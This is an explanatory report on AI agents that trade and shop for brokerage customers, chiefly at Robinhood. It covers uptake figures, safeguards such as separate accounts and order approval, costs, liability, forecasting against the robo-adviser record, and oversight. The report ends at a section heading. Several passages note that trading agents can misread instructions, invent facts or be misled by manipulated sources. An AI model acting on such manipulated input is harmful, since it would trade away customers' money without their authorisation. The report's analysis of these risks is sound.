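The best-documented products come from Robinhood, a US brokerage app with roughly 29 million customers. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect an agent they already used, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems operate outside services. Agents could trade only shares at first, and Robinhood has since added options and crypto, according to the comparison site Finder. The Decoder reported that setup worked only on a desktop computer and that customers had to wait for an access email, so the first users were probably keener and more comfortable with software than most.

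In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents that run inside its own app without outside software. The customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it, chooses a model and types instructions. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the choices were two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Roberts wrote that all of the roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement promised the agents "soon" to eligible US customers. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops that would let an agent repeat an instruction around the clock.

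Several competitors have similar products, including Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that announced Coinbase for Agents in June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. Roberts lists Coinbase, eToro and Public among the firms whose users can connect their own agents through MCP. Finder instead describes Public as keeping the AI inside its own app, so Public may offer both. Finder also says that Webull accepts outside agents and lets them trade futures, which Robinhood does not, and that SoFi's tool only carries out strategies the customer has already reviewed. Schwab and E-Trade, which both sell robo-advisers, are not on Crowdfund Insider's list, and the site attributes their absence to fear of risk and unanswered regulatory questions.

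Robinhood also lets agents spend money. A customer can link an agent to a virtual Robinhood credit card and ask it to buy a pair of trainers when the price drops below $300, or to order cake ingredients for no more than $50.

### From a sentence to a trade

Suppose a customer with $15,000 at Robinhood moves $500 into a separate account for an agent and types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", an example Roberts gives. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools that an outside agent can use to carry this out. A typical sequence would be:

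1. The model interprets the sentence and searches for Ford's ticker symbol.
2. It looks up the cash available in the account and the current share price. At an invented price of $12.50, $200 buys 16 shares.
3. It asks Robinhood to simulate the order. The simulation returns any warnings and moves no money.
4. If approval is on, the customer sees the order and accepts or rejects it.
5. The agent places the order. Robinhood sends a notification to the customer's phone and adds the trade to an activity feed.

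If the model misread $200 as $20,000, the separate account would still limit it to spending $500. Roberts reports that users can also limit how much an agent trades at a time, so a $250 limit would stop a mistaken $500 order. Approval can catch an error within both limits, such as an order for the wrong company.

How well approval works depends on which kind of agent the customer uses. With Robinhood's own agents, it is on by default and the customer can switch it off. For outside agents, Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling approvals out and that some customers don't have them yet. Those customers can tell the agent to ask first, but they then depend on the agent to understand that instruction. Robinhood lists simulating an order and placing one as separate tools, and doesn't state that an agent must simulate an order before placing it.

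The separate account protects the customer's other money but not their information. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that an outside agent can trade in only one of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all of them. Once the data reaches the AI company, that company's terms govern it.

"Buy $200 of Ford stock" is also an unusually easy instruction to check, because the customer can compare the order with it. In another of Robinhood's examples, the customer asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain", without naming a company, number of shares or amount. If the agent proposes 15 unfamiliar stocks, the customer sees each order before approving it, but that doesn't show whether the agent chose well.

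A third example is an instruction to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day, which is a fixed rule much like a robo-adviser's. Each purchase would be small and match the instruction exactly, so a limit per trade would not block any of them. After five such days, the customer's whole $500 would be in one falling stock, and the agent would stop buying only because no cash was left.

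The credit card has similar safeguards. The customer sets a spending limit on the virtual card, and the agent never receives the main card's number. Unlike with the app's trading agents, customers must opt in if they want to approve each purchase. The spending limit caps how much a customer can lose to a mistake, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying a bad dog toy that has five-star reviews. Robinhood promises that its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help settle disputes.

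### Accounts, money and trades

Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 of what the company calls agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information. By late September there were over 150,000, about 0.5% of the company's 28.5 million customers with funded accounts. IT Finanzmagazin's *Agentic Trading* (2026) called this uptake modest. Finder gives a newer, undated count of about 200,000, or 0.7%. The first 70,000 openings took about six weeks and the next 80,000 about twelve, so the weekly pace roughly halved over the summer. Early enthusiasts probably account for much of the initial rush, and everyone who joined in those months had to set up the connection themselves.

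On October 27, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that customers held more than $250 million in these accounts, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. With 150,000 to 200,000 accounts, the average balance is between $1,250 and $1,700, compared with about $14,000 for the average Robinhood customer. Tenev noted that the accounts start empty, so customers chose to move in every dollar. He also said use and trading were accelerating. This could happen even as account openings slowed if existing account holders were trading more.

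The most quoted figure, nearly 30 million a day, is the number of times agents use Robinhood's tools, according to the company's announcement. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" that often, but looking up a price also counts as a use. Thirty million uses a day is about 200 per account. An agent that checked the prices of 20 stocks with one request every two minutes would make 195 requests in a normal trading day without buying anything.

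Trading volume is a better guide to activity. Finder puts the total at more than $1.6 billion, over six times the money in the accounts in late October. This comparison is rough because balances were smaller earlier in the year, and the total may be inflated by counting options at the value of the underlying shares. Even so, a customer who bought shares once and held them would have traded only as much as they deposited. When the robo-adviser in the earlier example rebalanced an $11,800 portfolio, it sold $720 and bought $720, which together equal about an eighth of the account.

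Robinhood's account totals don't show how much customers have delegated to their agents. One customer may only ask the agent questions about a portfolio, another may approve every order, and a third may let it trade all night. Robinhood counts each as one account and doesn't separate customers who kept order approval on from those who switched it off. Abhishek Fatehpuria, the Robinhood vice president in charge of brokerage products, told The Information that some customers appeared to use their accounts mainly for research. Others compared an agent's results with their own or set different agents against each other. At the May launch, he said some were testing hypotheses and some were rebalancing, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026).

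These figures also leave out how many customers made money, lost it or gave up after a few weeks. They count trading accounts, not credit cards, so they don't show how many people let an agent shop for them.

Far more people ask an AI about money than let it act for them. In a Credit One Bank survey reported by Money, just over one in four consumers had sought financial advice from an AI app or chatbot in the past year, and 20% had made a significant financial decision based mainly on what it recommended. Money's article is unclear about whether that 20% refers to all consumers or only to those who had asked, which would be about 5% of all consumers. Either way, the share is many times the 0.7% of Robinhood customers who had opened an agentic account, though the two groups differ.

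Robinhood's robo-adviser is a closer comparison, since the company, the app and many of the potential customers are the same. It opened in 2025 and had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion under management by late April 2026, according to The Information. That is about $5,600 per customer, three to four times the average in an agentic account. The $1.6 billion is money held, while Finder's figure for agents is money traded. The gap may narrow, because the robo-adviser had existed for longer and people add money over time.

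### Agents compared with robo-advisers

| | Robo-adviser | AI agent at a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Typically 0.25% of assets a year | No advice fee, but possible charges for the model and data, plus the cost of frequent trading |
| Human contact | Advisers at most firms, often only for larger balances | No adviser |
| Approval | Client accepts a mix once, then the program has standing authority | On by default for Robinhood's own agents, and the customer can switch it off |
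| Legal responsibility | Firm owes a fiduciary duty | Robinhood holds the customer responsible for every trade |
| Predictability | Fixed rules and a short list of funds | Depends on the model, the wording and the information it finds |
| Purpose | Hold a diversified mix, mostly of index funds | Sold largely for active trading |

Trading through an agent can cost more than using a robo-adviser, especially for small accounts. Opening an account takes no minimum deposit, and Robinhood charges no commission on shares. OpenAI's cheaper model is free in the app until the end of 2026. Customers will then pay for usage, and executives told Roberts the charge would be negligible for most transactions. But Robinhood also sells data services for agents at $5 to $30 a month after a free month. A $10 subscription costs $120 a year, or 9.6% of a $1,250 account, while a robo-adviser charging 0.25% would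 take about $3. Flat fees take a larger share of small accounts, as they did with Betterment's smallest clients, and accounts opened as experiments are usually small.

Trading costs money even without commission, because a share's buying price is slightly higher than its selling price. If that gap costs 0.05% of each trade, an account that trades six times its value loses 0.3%, more than a robo-adviser's fee for a full year.

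Robinhood also earns money differently from a robo-adviser that charges a percentage of assets, which earns the same whether or not its program trades. Trading firms pay Robinhood for sending them customers' orders, and trading brought in most of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Information. Robinhood therefore gains when agents trade more, even if the customer doesn't. This incentive is at least easier to find than the one behind Schwab's cash, since Robinhood reports this revenue to its shareholders.

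Most early agent users did without a human adviser, as Wealthfront's clients do. Robinhood began introducing customers to independent human advisers in June, but as a separate service. Unlike with Wealthfront's program, customers can talk to an agent and ask why it proposed a trade. Greig and colleagues estimated that Vanguard's better advisers kept clients mostly through comfort, not confidence in returns. A patient conversation with a chatbot might provide some of that comfort, but nobody has measured whether it does.

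Defaults also differ. A robo-adviser's client who does nothing stays invested and lets the program trade. A Robinhood customer who does nothing has no agentic account, and one who opens an account and leaves the settings alone must approve each trade. Customers therefore have to take several deliberate steps to delegate trading to an agent, which makes the 0.7% a better measure of willingness than the far larger share of American workers in default retirement funds. On the October call, Tenev gave an example of the opposite arrangement. The US Treasury had opened investment accounts called Trump Accounts for nearly 70 million children, about 350 times the number of customers who had opened an agentic account.

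Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments suggest that the right to reject a trade should make more people willing to try an agent. Those people may then leave many of its requests unanswered. The French savers responded to fewer than half of their robo-adviser's alerts, which came once every several months, and agents are likely to ask more often. Agents that run in loops will make approval still more awkward, because one that finds an opportunity at 3 a.m. must either wait for its owner to wake up or have permission to trade alone. Customers who want the trading "while you sleep" that Robinhood advertises have a strong reason to turn off the approval requirement.

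### Who answers for the agent's choices

Robinhood sells both kinds of service under different legal terms. Its robo-adviser customers are clients of Robinhood Asset Management, an SEC-regulated investment adviser that owes them a fiduciary duty. Its agentic accounts are "self-directed", and Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", including those the agent makes without asking. It also states that it does not supervise or audit the agents and is not responsible for losses from their decisions.

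Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice. The company compares acting on an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison fits the May product fairly well, since the customer chose the agent, perhaps paid for it, and could have used it at another broker. It fits the September product less well, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, builds the agent into its app, feeds it market data, sells it further data and earns money on the resulting trades. In Robinhood's favour, the customer still sets the strategy and by default approves each order, which a robo-adviser's client does not. Roberts describes the law as unsettled.

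These accounts are also evidence on whether people delegate because somebody else is legally responsible. Up to 200,000 customers opened an account on terms that make them liable for everything the agent does, so legal protection can't be necessary for everyone. They put in far less than customers put into the robo-adviser, as one would expect if protection affects how much people hand over. But the gap could also arise because people risk less on an experiment, or because the robo-adviser's funds suit long-term savings. Robinhood could separate these explanations by offering the same agent with and without a guarantee against unauthorised trades, and comparing deposits.

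Predictability may matter more to customers than the legal terms, because customers can observe how predictable a service is. Vanguard's clients can work out in advance when the program will rebalance, but an agent's next trade depends on how a language model interprets the instruction and the day's news. Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information, and the brokerage regulator FINRA has listed AI agents as a new area of risk. Finder cites an academic review that found that trading agents sometimes invent facts and that manipulated sources can mislead them.

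Some faults are harder to notice with an agent than with a robo-adviser, because a customer who gives an agent a vague instruction has no target mix to check the account against, as Wahed's clients did. However, customers who are notified of every trade learn more, and sooner, than they would from the quarterly statements that many robo-adviser clients rarely open. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported the central risk, which is that customers could lose everything in the account. For the average account, that would be less than $2,000.

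### Whether agents help people who trade

Robinhood presents its agents as the next step in opening finance to everyone. Tenev described them as "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". Semafor wrote that anyone with a Robinhood account could now compete more closely with institutional investors, which have long used automated systems. The companies' argument resembles the one for robo-advisers, which gave people with small balances a service that only richer people could previously afford.

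Robo-advisers gave people access to diversified portfolios at low cost, while agents give them better tools for active trading, which means buying and selling in the hope of beating the market. *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026), a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, argues that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or underperform.

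Simple arithmetic supports the critics. If the whole market returns 7% in a year, all investors together earn 7% before costs. Index fund investors who hold the whole market earn 7% minus a small fee, so active traders as a group must also earn 7% before their own, higher costs. One trader can beat the market only if another falls behind. An agent available to 29 million people, running on the same few models and the same data, is unlikely to give most of them an advantage over each other. Roberts also worries that many agents might buy or sell the same investment at once and make prices swing more.

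Supporters can answer that small investors might win at the expense of professionals. Crowdfund Insider claims several examples of agents beating the market, including a draft study from January 2026, *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. But that study covers a system its researchers built to predict stock returns, which is different from a customer typing a sentence into an app. If such a method worked, other traders would copy it until the advantage shrank.

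Trading firms will soon have evidence of whether agents spot good trades early. The Information explains that these firms pay brokers more for orders that are unlikely to signal a coming price move. The firms profit from the gap between buying and selling prices, and lose when the customer knows something they don't. If agents spotted good trades early, trading firms would pay less for their orders. If the firms continue to pay well, they probably expect agents' users to be no better informed than other small investors. The payments also depend on which stocks people trade, so a fair test would compare agents' orders with ordinary customers' orders in the same stocks.

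An agent that never beats the market could still help some of its users. Semafor pointed out that everyday investors are prone to panic when markets dip. An agent following a rule avoids that problem, though its owner can disconnect it in a moment. Agents can also do a robo-adviser's job. In one of Robinhood's examples, the user asks the agent to rebalance to 20% in one investment and 80% in another, and the company's May announcement described a long-term investor checking whether a portfolio was too concentrated. An agent might help people who would have traded shares anyway to trade more sensibly, but those who move $1,250 out of an index fund to try one will, on average, probably end up with less. Robinhood knows which accounts the money came from, so it could tell which kind of customer is more common.

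## How to forecast the uptake of AI agents from this record

In 2015, robo-advisers were about where AI agents are now. A small, keen group had signed up, growth was fast, and consultants were publishing forecasts for five and ten years ahead. Those dates have passed, so anyone forecasting the use of AI agents can check how accurate the earlier forecasts were.

### What forecasters expected of robo-advisers

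In the best-known forecast, from June 2015, the consulting firm A.T. Kearney estimated that robo-advisers held 0.5% of Americans' investable assets. It predicted that they would hold 2.7% by 2018 and 5.6%, or more than $2 trillion, by 2020, as Euromoney's *Fintech* reported. KPMG's *Robo advising* (2016) gives the yearly path, from $0.3 trillion in 2016 to $2.2 trillion in 2020. Half of the 2020 total would come from money people had already invested elsewhere.

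A.T. Kearney also surveyed 4,000 consumers with money to invest. According to InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015), 4% said they were extremely likely to use a robo-adviser, 10% very likely, 19% likely and 36% somewhat likely. The headline's "most investors" is a majority only if it includes those who were somewhat likely.

A.T. Kearney also looked at exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares. ETFs had grown from 0.2% of US investable assets in 1999 to 4.9% in 2013. The firm expected robo-advisers to grow much faster because information now travelled more quickly.

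The table lists its forecast beside four others. The research firm Cerulli's figures come from InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015), MyPrivateBanking's from Wessel's *The Algorithm Who Advised Me* (2015), Deloitte's from ThinkAdvisor (2015), and BI Intelligence's from Business Insider's *THE ROBO-ADVISING REPORT*.

| Forecaster | What it covered | Forecast | Later count |
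|---|---|---|---|
| MyPrivateBanking | World, only money the services control | $255 billion within five years of early 2015 | At least $220 billion in early 2020 |
| A.T. Kearney | US, "solely online" services in its survey | $2.2 trillion in 2020 | $220 billion to $735 billion |
| Cerulli | Start-ups and large brokers, with or without human staff | $489 billion in 2020 | $220 billion to $735 billion |
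| BI Intelligence | World | About $8 trillion in 2020 | $980 billion at most |
| Deloitte | US | $5 trillion to $7 trillion in 2025 | $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024 |

The range for 2020 is wide because two counts from about the same time differ. The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020) put American robo-advisers at just over a tenth of the $2.2 trillion forecast. InvestmentNews' *Robo-advisers continue swift asset growth* reported $980.5 billion worldwide, with three-quarters of it (about $735 billion) in the United States.

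The smaller count fits the other evidence better. Vanguard's hybrid service held $115 billion in February 2019, over half of all robo-advised money, which implies a total below $230 billion. According to the same InvestmentNews article, American digital advisers' assets grew by only 10% in the first three quarters of that year. The larger count must include services that the smaller one leaves out.

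### Errors of definition, timing and ceiling

Some forecasts started from the wrong baseline. If A.T. Kearney's 0.5% was a share of roughly the $32 trillion that Deloitte counted as US retail assets, robo-advisers would have held about $160 billion in 2015. Cerulli counted $18.7 billion that November, even with Schwab and Vanguard included. Deloitte estimated that American robo-advisers held under $100 billion in 2015, but a Deloitte manager told Silicon Republic's *Robo-advisers* (2016) that the global figure for that year was $500 billion and would reach $16 trillion by 2025. MyPrivateBanking estimated that more than four-fifths of the world's robo-advised money was in the United States at the end of 2014, so the two Deloitte figures probably don't cover the same services.

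A wide definition also lets a firm report growth by moving its own customers from one service to another. KPMG cites a trade report that almost half of the money in Vanguard's new hybrid service came from a more expensive Vanguard service, whose clients had already delegated their investments to the firm. If "solely online" is read strictly, A.T. Kearney's forecast was far less accurate than the table suggests. Even in mid-2025, the investment business of Wealthfront, which has no human advisers, held less than 2% of the sum forecast for 2020.

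If Cerulli was wrong, it was about timing. On the smaller count, robo-advisers had less than half of the $489 billion it forecast in early 2020, but they had passed that amount by 2024. Cerulli also correctly expected the large firms to lead the growth. S&P Global Market Intelligence forecast growth from about $100 billion in 2016 to more than $450 billion by 2021, which may have been only a little early. Later forecasts were not always more accurate. Aite, another research firm, had data up to late 2019 and still expected $1.26 trillion in American digital advice in 2023. Morningstar's estimate for 2024 is between 50% and 60% of that.

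Deloitte may have overestimated how much of the market robo-advisers could win. It expected them to manage 10% to 15% of US retail assets by 2025, partly because they appealed to younger generations who would grow richer. They managed about 2% in 2024. The Wealth Advisor reports an undated Condor Capital count of more than $1 trillion, but even that would be only about a fifth of the low end of Deloitte's forecast.

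People in the industry disagree about whether demand for robo-advisers is small or just delayed. Matthias Memminger of the consulting firm Bain told The Globe and Mail that relying on an algorithm is "a leap of faith very few people are willing to make". The same article attributed the low totals to millennials' lack of money to invest, which should become less of a problem over time. Amy Arnott, a strategist at Morningstar, said in its *Advisory Services* that only a very small percentage of investors want to deal with a robo-adviser.

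The totals don't show whether the share will keep growing or level off. If it rose from about 0.3% in 2015 to 2% in 2024, it grew by about 23% a year, and at that pace it would reach 10% in about 2032. But the same record would also fit a ceiling of 3%.

A.T. Kearney would have done better to follow its own comparison with ETFs, whose share of assets grew by about 26% a year between 1999 and 2013. At that pace, robo-advisers' share would have risen from 0.5% in 2015 to 1.6% in 2020, or about $600 billion, instead of the 5.6% the firm forecast. The firm set aside this reasonable precedent because it believed things now move much faster.

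A.T. Kearney also had an early sign that its forecast was too high. S&P estimated that robo-advisers managed about a third of the $300 billion A.T. Kearney had forecast for 2016. Yet Bob Hedges, who wrote the forecast, told the journalist John Greenwood that year that consumer interest was double what the firm had expected. A KPMG survey gave him some support. More than 75% of the 1,500 bank clients surveyed said they were at least somewhat likely to consider a proposed service that would invest in ETFs, though about half were unfamiliar with ETFs.

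### Accounts, money, authority and retention

Most of these forecasters predicted amounts of money. For AI agents, a forecaster could predict how many accounts people open, how much money they delegate, how often they let an agent act without approval, or how many still use it a year later. These measures can move in different directions, so a forecaster has to choose which to predict.

Accounts are the easiest to count but show the least commitment, since some owners only ask questions. The money in them shows more commitment, but it also rises and falls with the market.

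How much authority people give their agents matters most for oversight, but brokers have not published it. The nearest figure comes from an Accenture survey, reported in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026), in which one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. The survey measured stated trust, which was a poor guide to the uptake of robo-advisers, since far more people said they were open to using one than ever did.

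Retention needs a definition before anyone can forecast it, because Wealthfront's rule and Vanguard's would give different rates for the same customers.

The four quantities (the share of customers who open an account, the share who keep using it, the share who let the agent trade without approval, and the average balance) multiply together, so errors in them compound. As an invented example, suppose 2% of a broker's million customers, or 20,000 people, open an agentic account, and 60% of those, or 12,000, still use it after a year. If a quarter of the remaining users let the agent trade without approval and keep an average of $1,500 in the account, 3,000 people have given standing authority over $4.5 million. If a forecaster's estimates of all four quantities are 50% too high, the forecast will be about five times the true sum (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

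### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

New products often spread along an S-shaped path. Use grows slowly at first, speeds up as more people hear of the product, and slows again as the supply of willing people runs out. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling (the share of people who will eventually use the product), r is the growth rate, t is time in years, and t0 is the time when the share reaches half of K. The constant e is about 2.718.

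Suppose 0.5% of people use AI agents to manage money now and r is 0.8 a year. These inputs are illustrative, though 0.5% is close to the share of Robinhood's customers who had an agentic account in September 2026. For a given ceiling, the starting share determines t0. With a ceiling of 8%, 0.5 = 8 / (1 + e^(0.8 × t0)), so e^(0.8 × t0) = 15 and t0 is about 3.4 years from now. With a ceiling of 40%, t0 is about 5.5 years away. Five years from now, the curve with the 8% ceiling gives 8 / (1 + e^(−0.8 × 1.6)), or about 6%.

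| Years from now | Ceiling of 8% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 39.0% |

After one year, the curves for a product that will stop at 8% and one that will reach 40% differ by about 0.06 percentage points. Even a perfectly random sample of 17,950 adults, the size of the FCA's 2024 survey, has a standard error of about 0.07 points when the true share is 1%. A survey of that size would probably not be enough to distinguish the two products at that stage.

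The reason is that on a logistic curve, the share grows at a rate of r × (1 − share/K). When the share is 0.5%, that is 0.75 a year with the lower ceiling and 0.79 with the higher one, because almost nobody has joined yet. In practice the forecaster doesn't know r either. A ceiling of 8% with r at 0.84 starts at the same growth rate as a ceiling of 40% with r at 0.8, but after five years the first gives a share of 6.5% and the second 16.3%. Better data on the first year can't solve this, so the ceiling has to be estimated from other evidence.

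Projecting past growth forward can mislead. In Britain, someone who projected the growth in robo-advice from 2020 to 2022 for another two years would have forecast that 3.2% of adults would use it in 2024, but the share stayed at 1.5%.

The curve also assumes that the ceiling, K, stays the same, but firms and governments can change it. New sign-ups on a logistic curve peak when the share reaches half the ceiling. If the slowdown in Robinhood's account openings over the summer of 2026 marked that peak, the ceiling would be below 1% of its customers. But the agents Robinhood announced in September need no outside software, so they are in effect a new product with its own ceiling.

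### Are robo-advisers the right comparison?

Forecasters who expect slow uptake can cite Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. They expect the technology to keep improving quickly, so their argument does not depend on agents staying weak. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

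Robo-advisers could already build a diversified portfolio in 2015, but most people who heard about them did not join. A more capable program would not have helped the German bank's customers who ignored its messages, or the French employees who started signing up but didn't finish. An AI agent can propose a portfolio in seconds, but its owner still has to open an account, move the money and decide how closely to watch it.

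However, the argument is better evidence about the speed of uptake than about its ceiling. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and nearly everyone in rich countries came to use both. Someone could accept everything these writers say about slow change and still expect AI agents to reach 40% of people eventually.

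One reason to expect fast uptake of AI agents is how quickly people have started using AI itself. In the 2024 survey, 3% of US households used AI for financial guidance, and in the 2026 poll, 18% of American adults seeking guidance did. The surveys asked different groups, so the figures don't establish a sixfold rise, but the change looks much faster than any in the general surveys of robo-advisers.

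Agents can also do far more than robo-advisers, which gives them a way to win customers that robo-advisers never had. A robo-adviser had to find people who wanted an investment account and persuade them one at a time, often at a cost that took years of fees to recover. An agent that already answers questions and buys groceries reaches its owner every day, even if the owner has no savings yet. After months of correct shopping orders, the owner might let it handle a monthly deposit.

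In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the commentator oliviahelens disputes the whole comparison with earlier technologies and suspects that readers favor Narayanan and Kapoor's essay because they want it to be true. She is mainly concerned with how urgently governments and researchers must prepare for AI. She could be right about that, but it wouldn't help us predict whether a 50-year-old will let a program trade in a retirement account.

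The agents' wider abilities may also matter less for investing than for shopping. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. An owner can easily check that an agent bought $200 of a named share, but may not know for a decade whether it chose a good portfolio, and so gets little of the feedback that would justify extending its permissions.

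Chatbots are the better guide to how many people will ask an agent about money or open an account out of curiosity. For how much of their savings people will hand over, it makes sense to use robo-advisers instead, because they are the only case in which the public has faced nearly the same decision. A forecast based on them may still be too high, since robo-adviser clients bought diversified funds and had a firm with a fiduciary duty.

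A forecaster who can't choose between the ceilings should publish both results, not just their average. With a 70% chance of the 8% ceiling and a 30% chance of the 40% ceiling, the average after five years is about 9%, which matches neither curve.

### Forecasts of agent use made in 2026

The market forecasts published in 2026 mostly concern shopping, and they differ much as the forecasts for robo-advisers did. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that AI-driven sales in the United States will grow from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion by 2030, or from about 3% to 15% of online sales. International Business Times' *Agentic Commerce Has Arrived, But Not Without Complications* (2026) reports that the trade group ICSC and the consulting firm McKinsey expect agents to handle up to $1 trillion of American consumer retail in 2030. EMARKETER's figures imply total online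 sales of about $2 trillion that year, so $1 trillion would be about half of all online sales, unless the ICSC and McKinsey forecast also covers purchases in shops.

Global forecasts vary just as much:

- Juniper Research expects $1.5 trillion of transactions through agents in 2030, by consumers and businesses together, according to Pérez (2026), in *El comercio agéntico podría mover 1,5 billones de dólares en 2030*.
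- The media agency PHD and the marketing research firm WARC expect $3.35 trillion from consumers alone (MediaPost's *PHD, WARC* (2026)), which is nearly 4% of the world's consumer spending (Reason Why's *Casi el 4% del gasto de los consumidores a nivel global*).
- McKinsey's range is $3 trillion to $5 trillion, as cited in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

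Different definitions could explain much of this. If a chatbot recommends a pair of shoes and the shopper pays for them, one firm may count the sale as AI-driven and another may not count it as an agent's purchase. Only the second definition is useful for measuring how much people delegate to agents.

The number of users can also overstate how much they delegate. Juniper forecasts 1.3 billion users of agentic commerce by 2031, according to MediaPost's *Agentic Commerce Forecast To Reach 1.3B Users By 2031* (2026). Dividing its forecast of $1.5 trillion in spending for 2030 by that number gives roughly $1,150 per user per year, or less than $100 a month, and the total includes purchases by businesses.

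Shopping forecasts also need care because they measure repeated use, while robo-adviser totals partly measure inertia. Someone who spends $2,000 through an agent this year adds to next year's total only by using it again, but $2,000 in a robo-adviser is counted until the client withdraws it. None of these forecasts covers investment accounts or the number of people who will let an agent pay without asking.

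MediaPost's *AI Agents Forecast To Drive $100B In Sales By Next Year* (2026) appeared in October, so its forecast for 2027 can be checked soon. If EMARKETER counts the same kind of sale, sales through agents would have to double in a year. Missing the target would be evidence against the larger forecasts for 2030, but hitting it would not confirm them, because sales can also double early on for a product whose eventual market is small.

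### Observations that should change a forecast

Brokers could help forecasters most by publishing the share of agent users who have switched approval off and how many are still active after a year. If 40% had switched it off within six months, forecasters should sharply raise their estimate of how much authority users delegate, even if the number of accounts had barely grown. Agents would look more like research tools if only 5% had done so, however many accounts there were.

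A change in defaults would affect the number of accounts most but reveal the least about what people want. If a large broker gave every customer an agent, the number of accounts would jump immediately, much as target-date funds spread once employers could use them by default. The forecast for accounts should then rise to match, but the estimate of people's willingness to use agents should hardly change. Turning approval off by default would have a larger effect, since experience with retirement plans suggests many customers would leave it off.

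The end of Robinhood's free use of OpenAI's cheaper model will be an early test of demand. If many accounts become inactive once customers start paying, some of the early uptake came from curious people who could try it for free.

Losses in a crash should mainly change the forecast for retention. Wealthfront's clients kept adding money through two short market falls, but they held diversified funds, while an agent's owner may hold five volatile shares. Retention would also depend on whether people blamed the market or the agent. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments suggest that a widely reported trading error could do more damage than a general fall in prices. If most users stayed through a long decline, the forecast for how much money people give agents to manage should go up, since those users would probably trust agents with larger sums.

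A clear liability rule, such as one requiring brokers to refund trades that a customer never authorised, should raise the forecast for the amount of money people delegate to agents more than the forecast for the number of accounts. Robinhood's customers opened agentic accounts without such protection, but kept small balances in them. If average balances rose soon after such a rule took effect, but not at brokers it didn't cover, that would be the best evidence yet that legal responsibility affects how much people delegate.

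Such a rule would need a way to prove what the customer authorised. Andrew Shikiar, writing for the World Economic Forum, argues that the growth of agent-led commerce depends on verifiable human authorisation and limits. He has an interest in that conclusion because he runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins, but the practical point is sound.

Companies can also limit uptake, whatever customers want. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, takes the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that people want agents to shop for them, but warns that retailers may not want agents on their sites. If several large retailers blocked agents, forecasts of spending through them should fall even if surveys showed growing trust. Brokers could also withdraw agents that cost more than they earn, as several banks did with their robo-advisers, which would reduce the number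 of users even if those users were content with the service.

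## Who should oversee AI agents that handle money

If an AI agent sells a customer's shares by mistake, responsibility could fall on the customer who wrote the instruction, the broker that carried out the order, or the AI company that built the model. Brokers generally treat the agent as the customer's tool and hold the customer responsible for what it does. Some members of Congress have asked whether companies that supply or host such agents should register with the SEC and owe a fiduciary duty. Researchers at Stanford and the non-profit Consumer Reports want developers to build agents that are loyal to their users, and they want testers to check that loyalty.

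### A sale on a false price

Suppose a customer buys 30 shares at $50 and tells an agent to sell if the price falls at least 10%, to $45 or below. One morning the shares still trade at about $50, but the agent reads a price of $44 on an outdated web page and sells all 30. Buyers still pay the market price of $49.95 a share, so the customer receives $1,498.50.

The immediate loss is $1.50. A customer who notices within the hour can buy the shares back at about the same price. A customer who doesn't look until three weeks later, when the shares have reached $55, has $1,498.50 instead of $1,650 and is $151.50 worse off. If the shares had fallen to $45 by then, the mistake would have saved the customer $148.50.

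This fault is much easier to spot than most of those the SEC found at robo-advisers, because the broker's notification shows a sale only 0.1% below the purchase price. Its cause is harder to prove because different parties hold the records.

| Record | Who is likely to have it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The AI company, or the broker if the agent runs in its app | The customer wanted a sale only after a 10% fall |
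| The price the agent read | The AI company, if it kept the agent's working | $44 |
| The order and the sale | The broker | 30 shares sold at $49.95 |
| The real price that morning | The broker and the exchange | About $50 |

The customer needs the $44 figure to show that the agent misread the market, but if the agent is an outside one, the broker may never have seen it. If the agent had looked up the price through the broker's own tools, the broker could have logged it.

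An ordinary stop order would have avoided the problem. The broker's system watches the price and sells once the shares trade at $45, so the model never has to read the price. An agent could simply place that order. This works only when the customer can state the rule precisely. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically, which no stop order can express.

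### The customer answers for the agent

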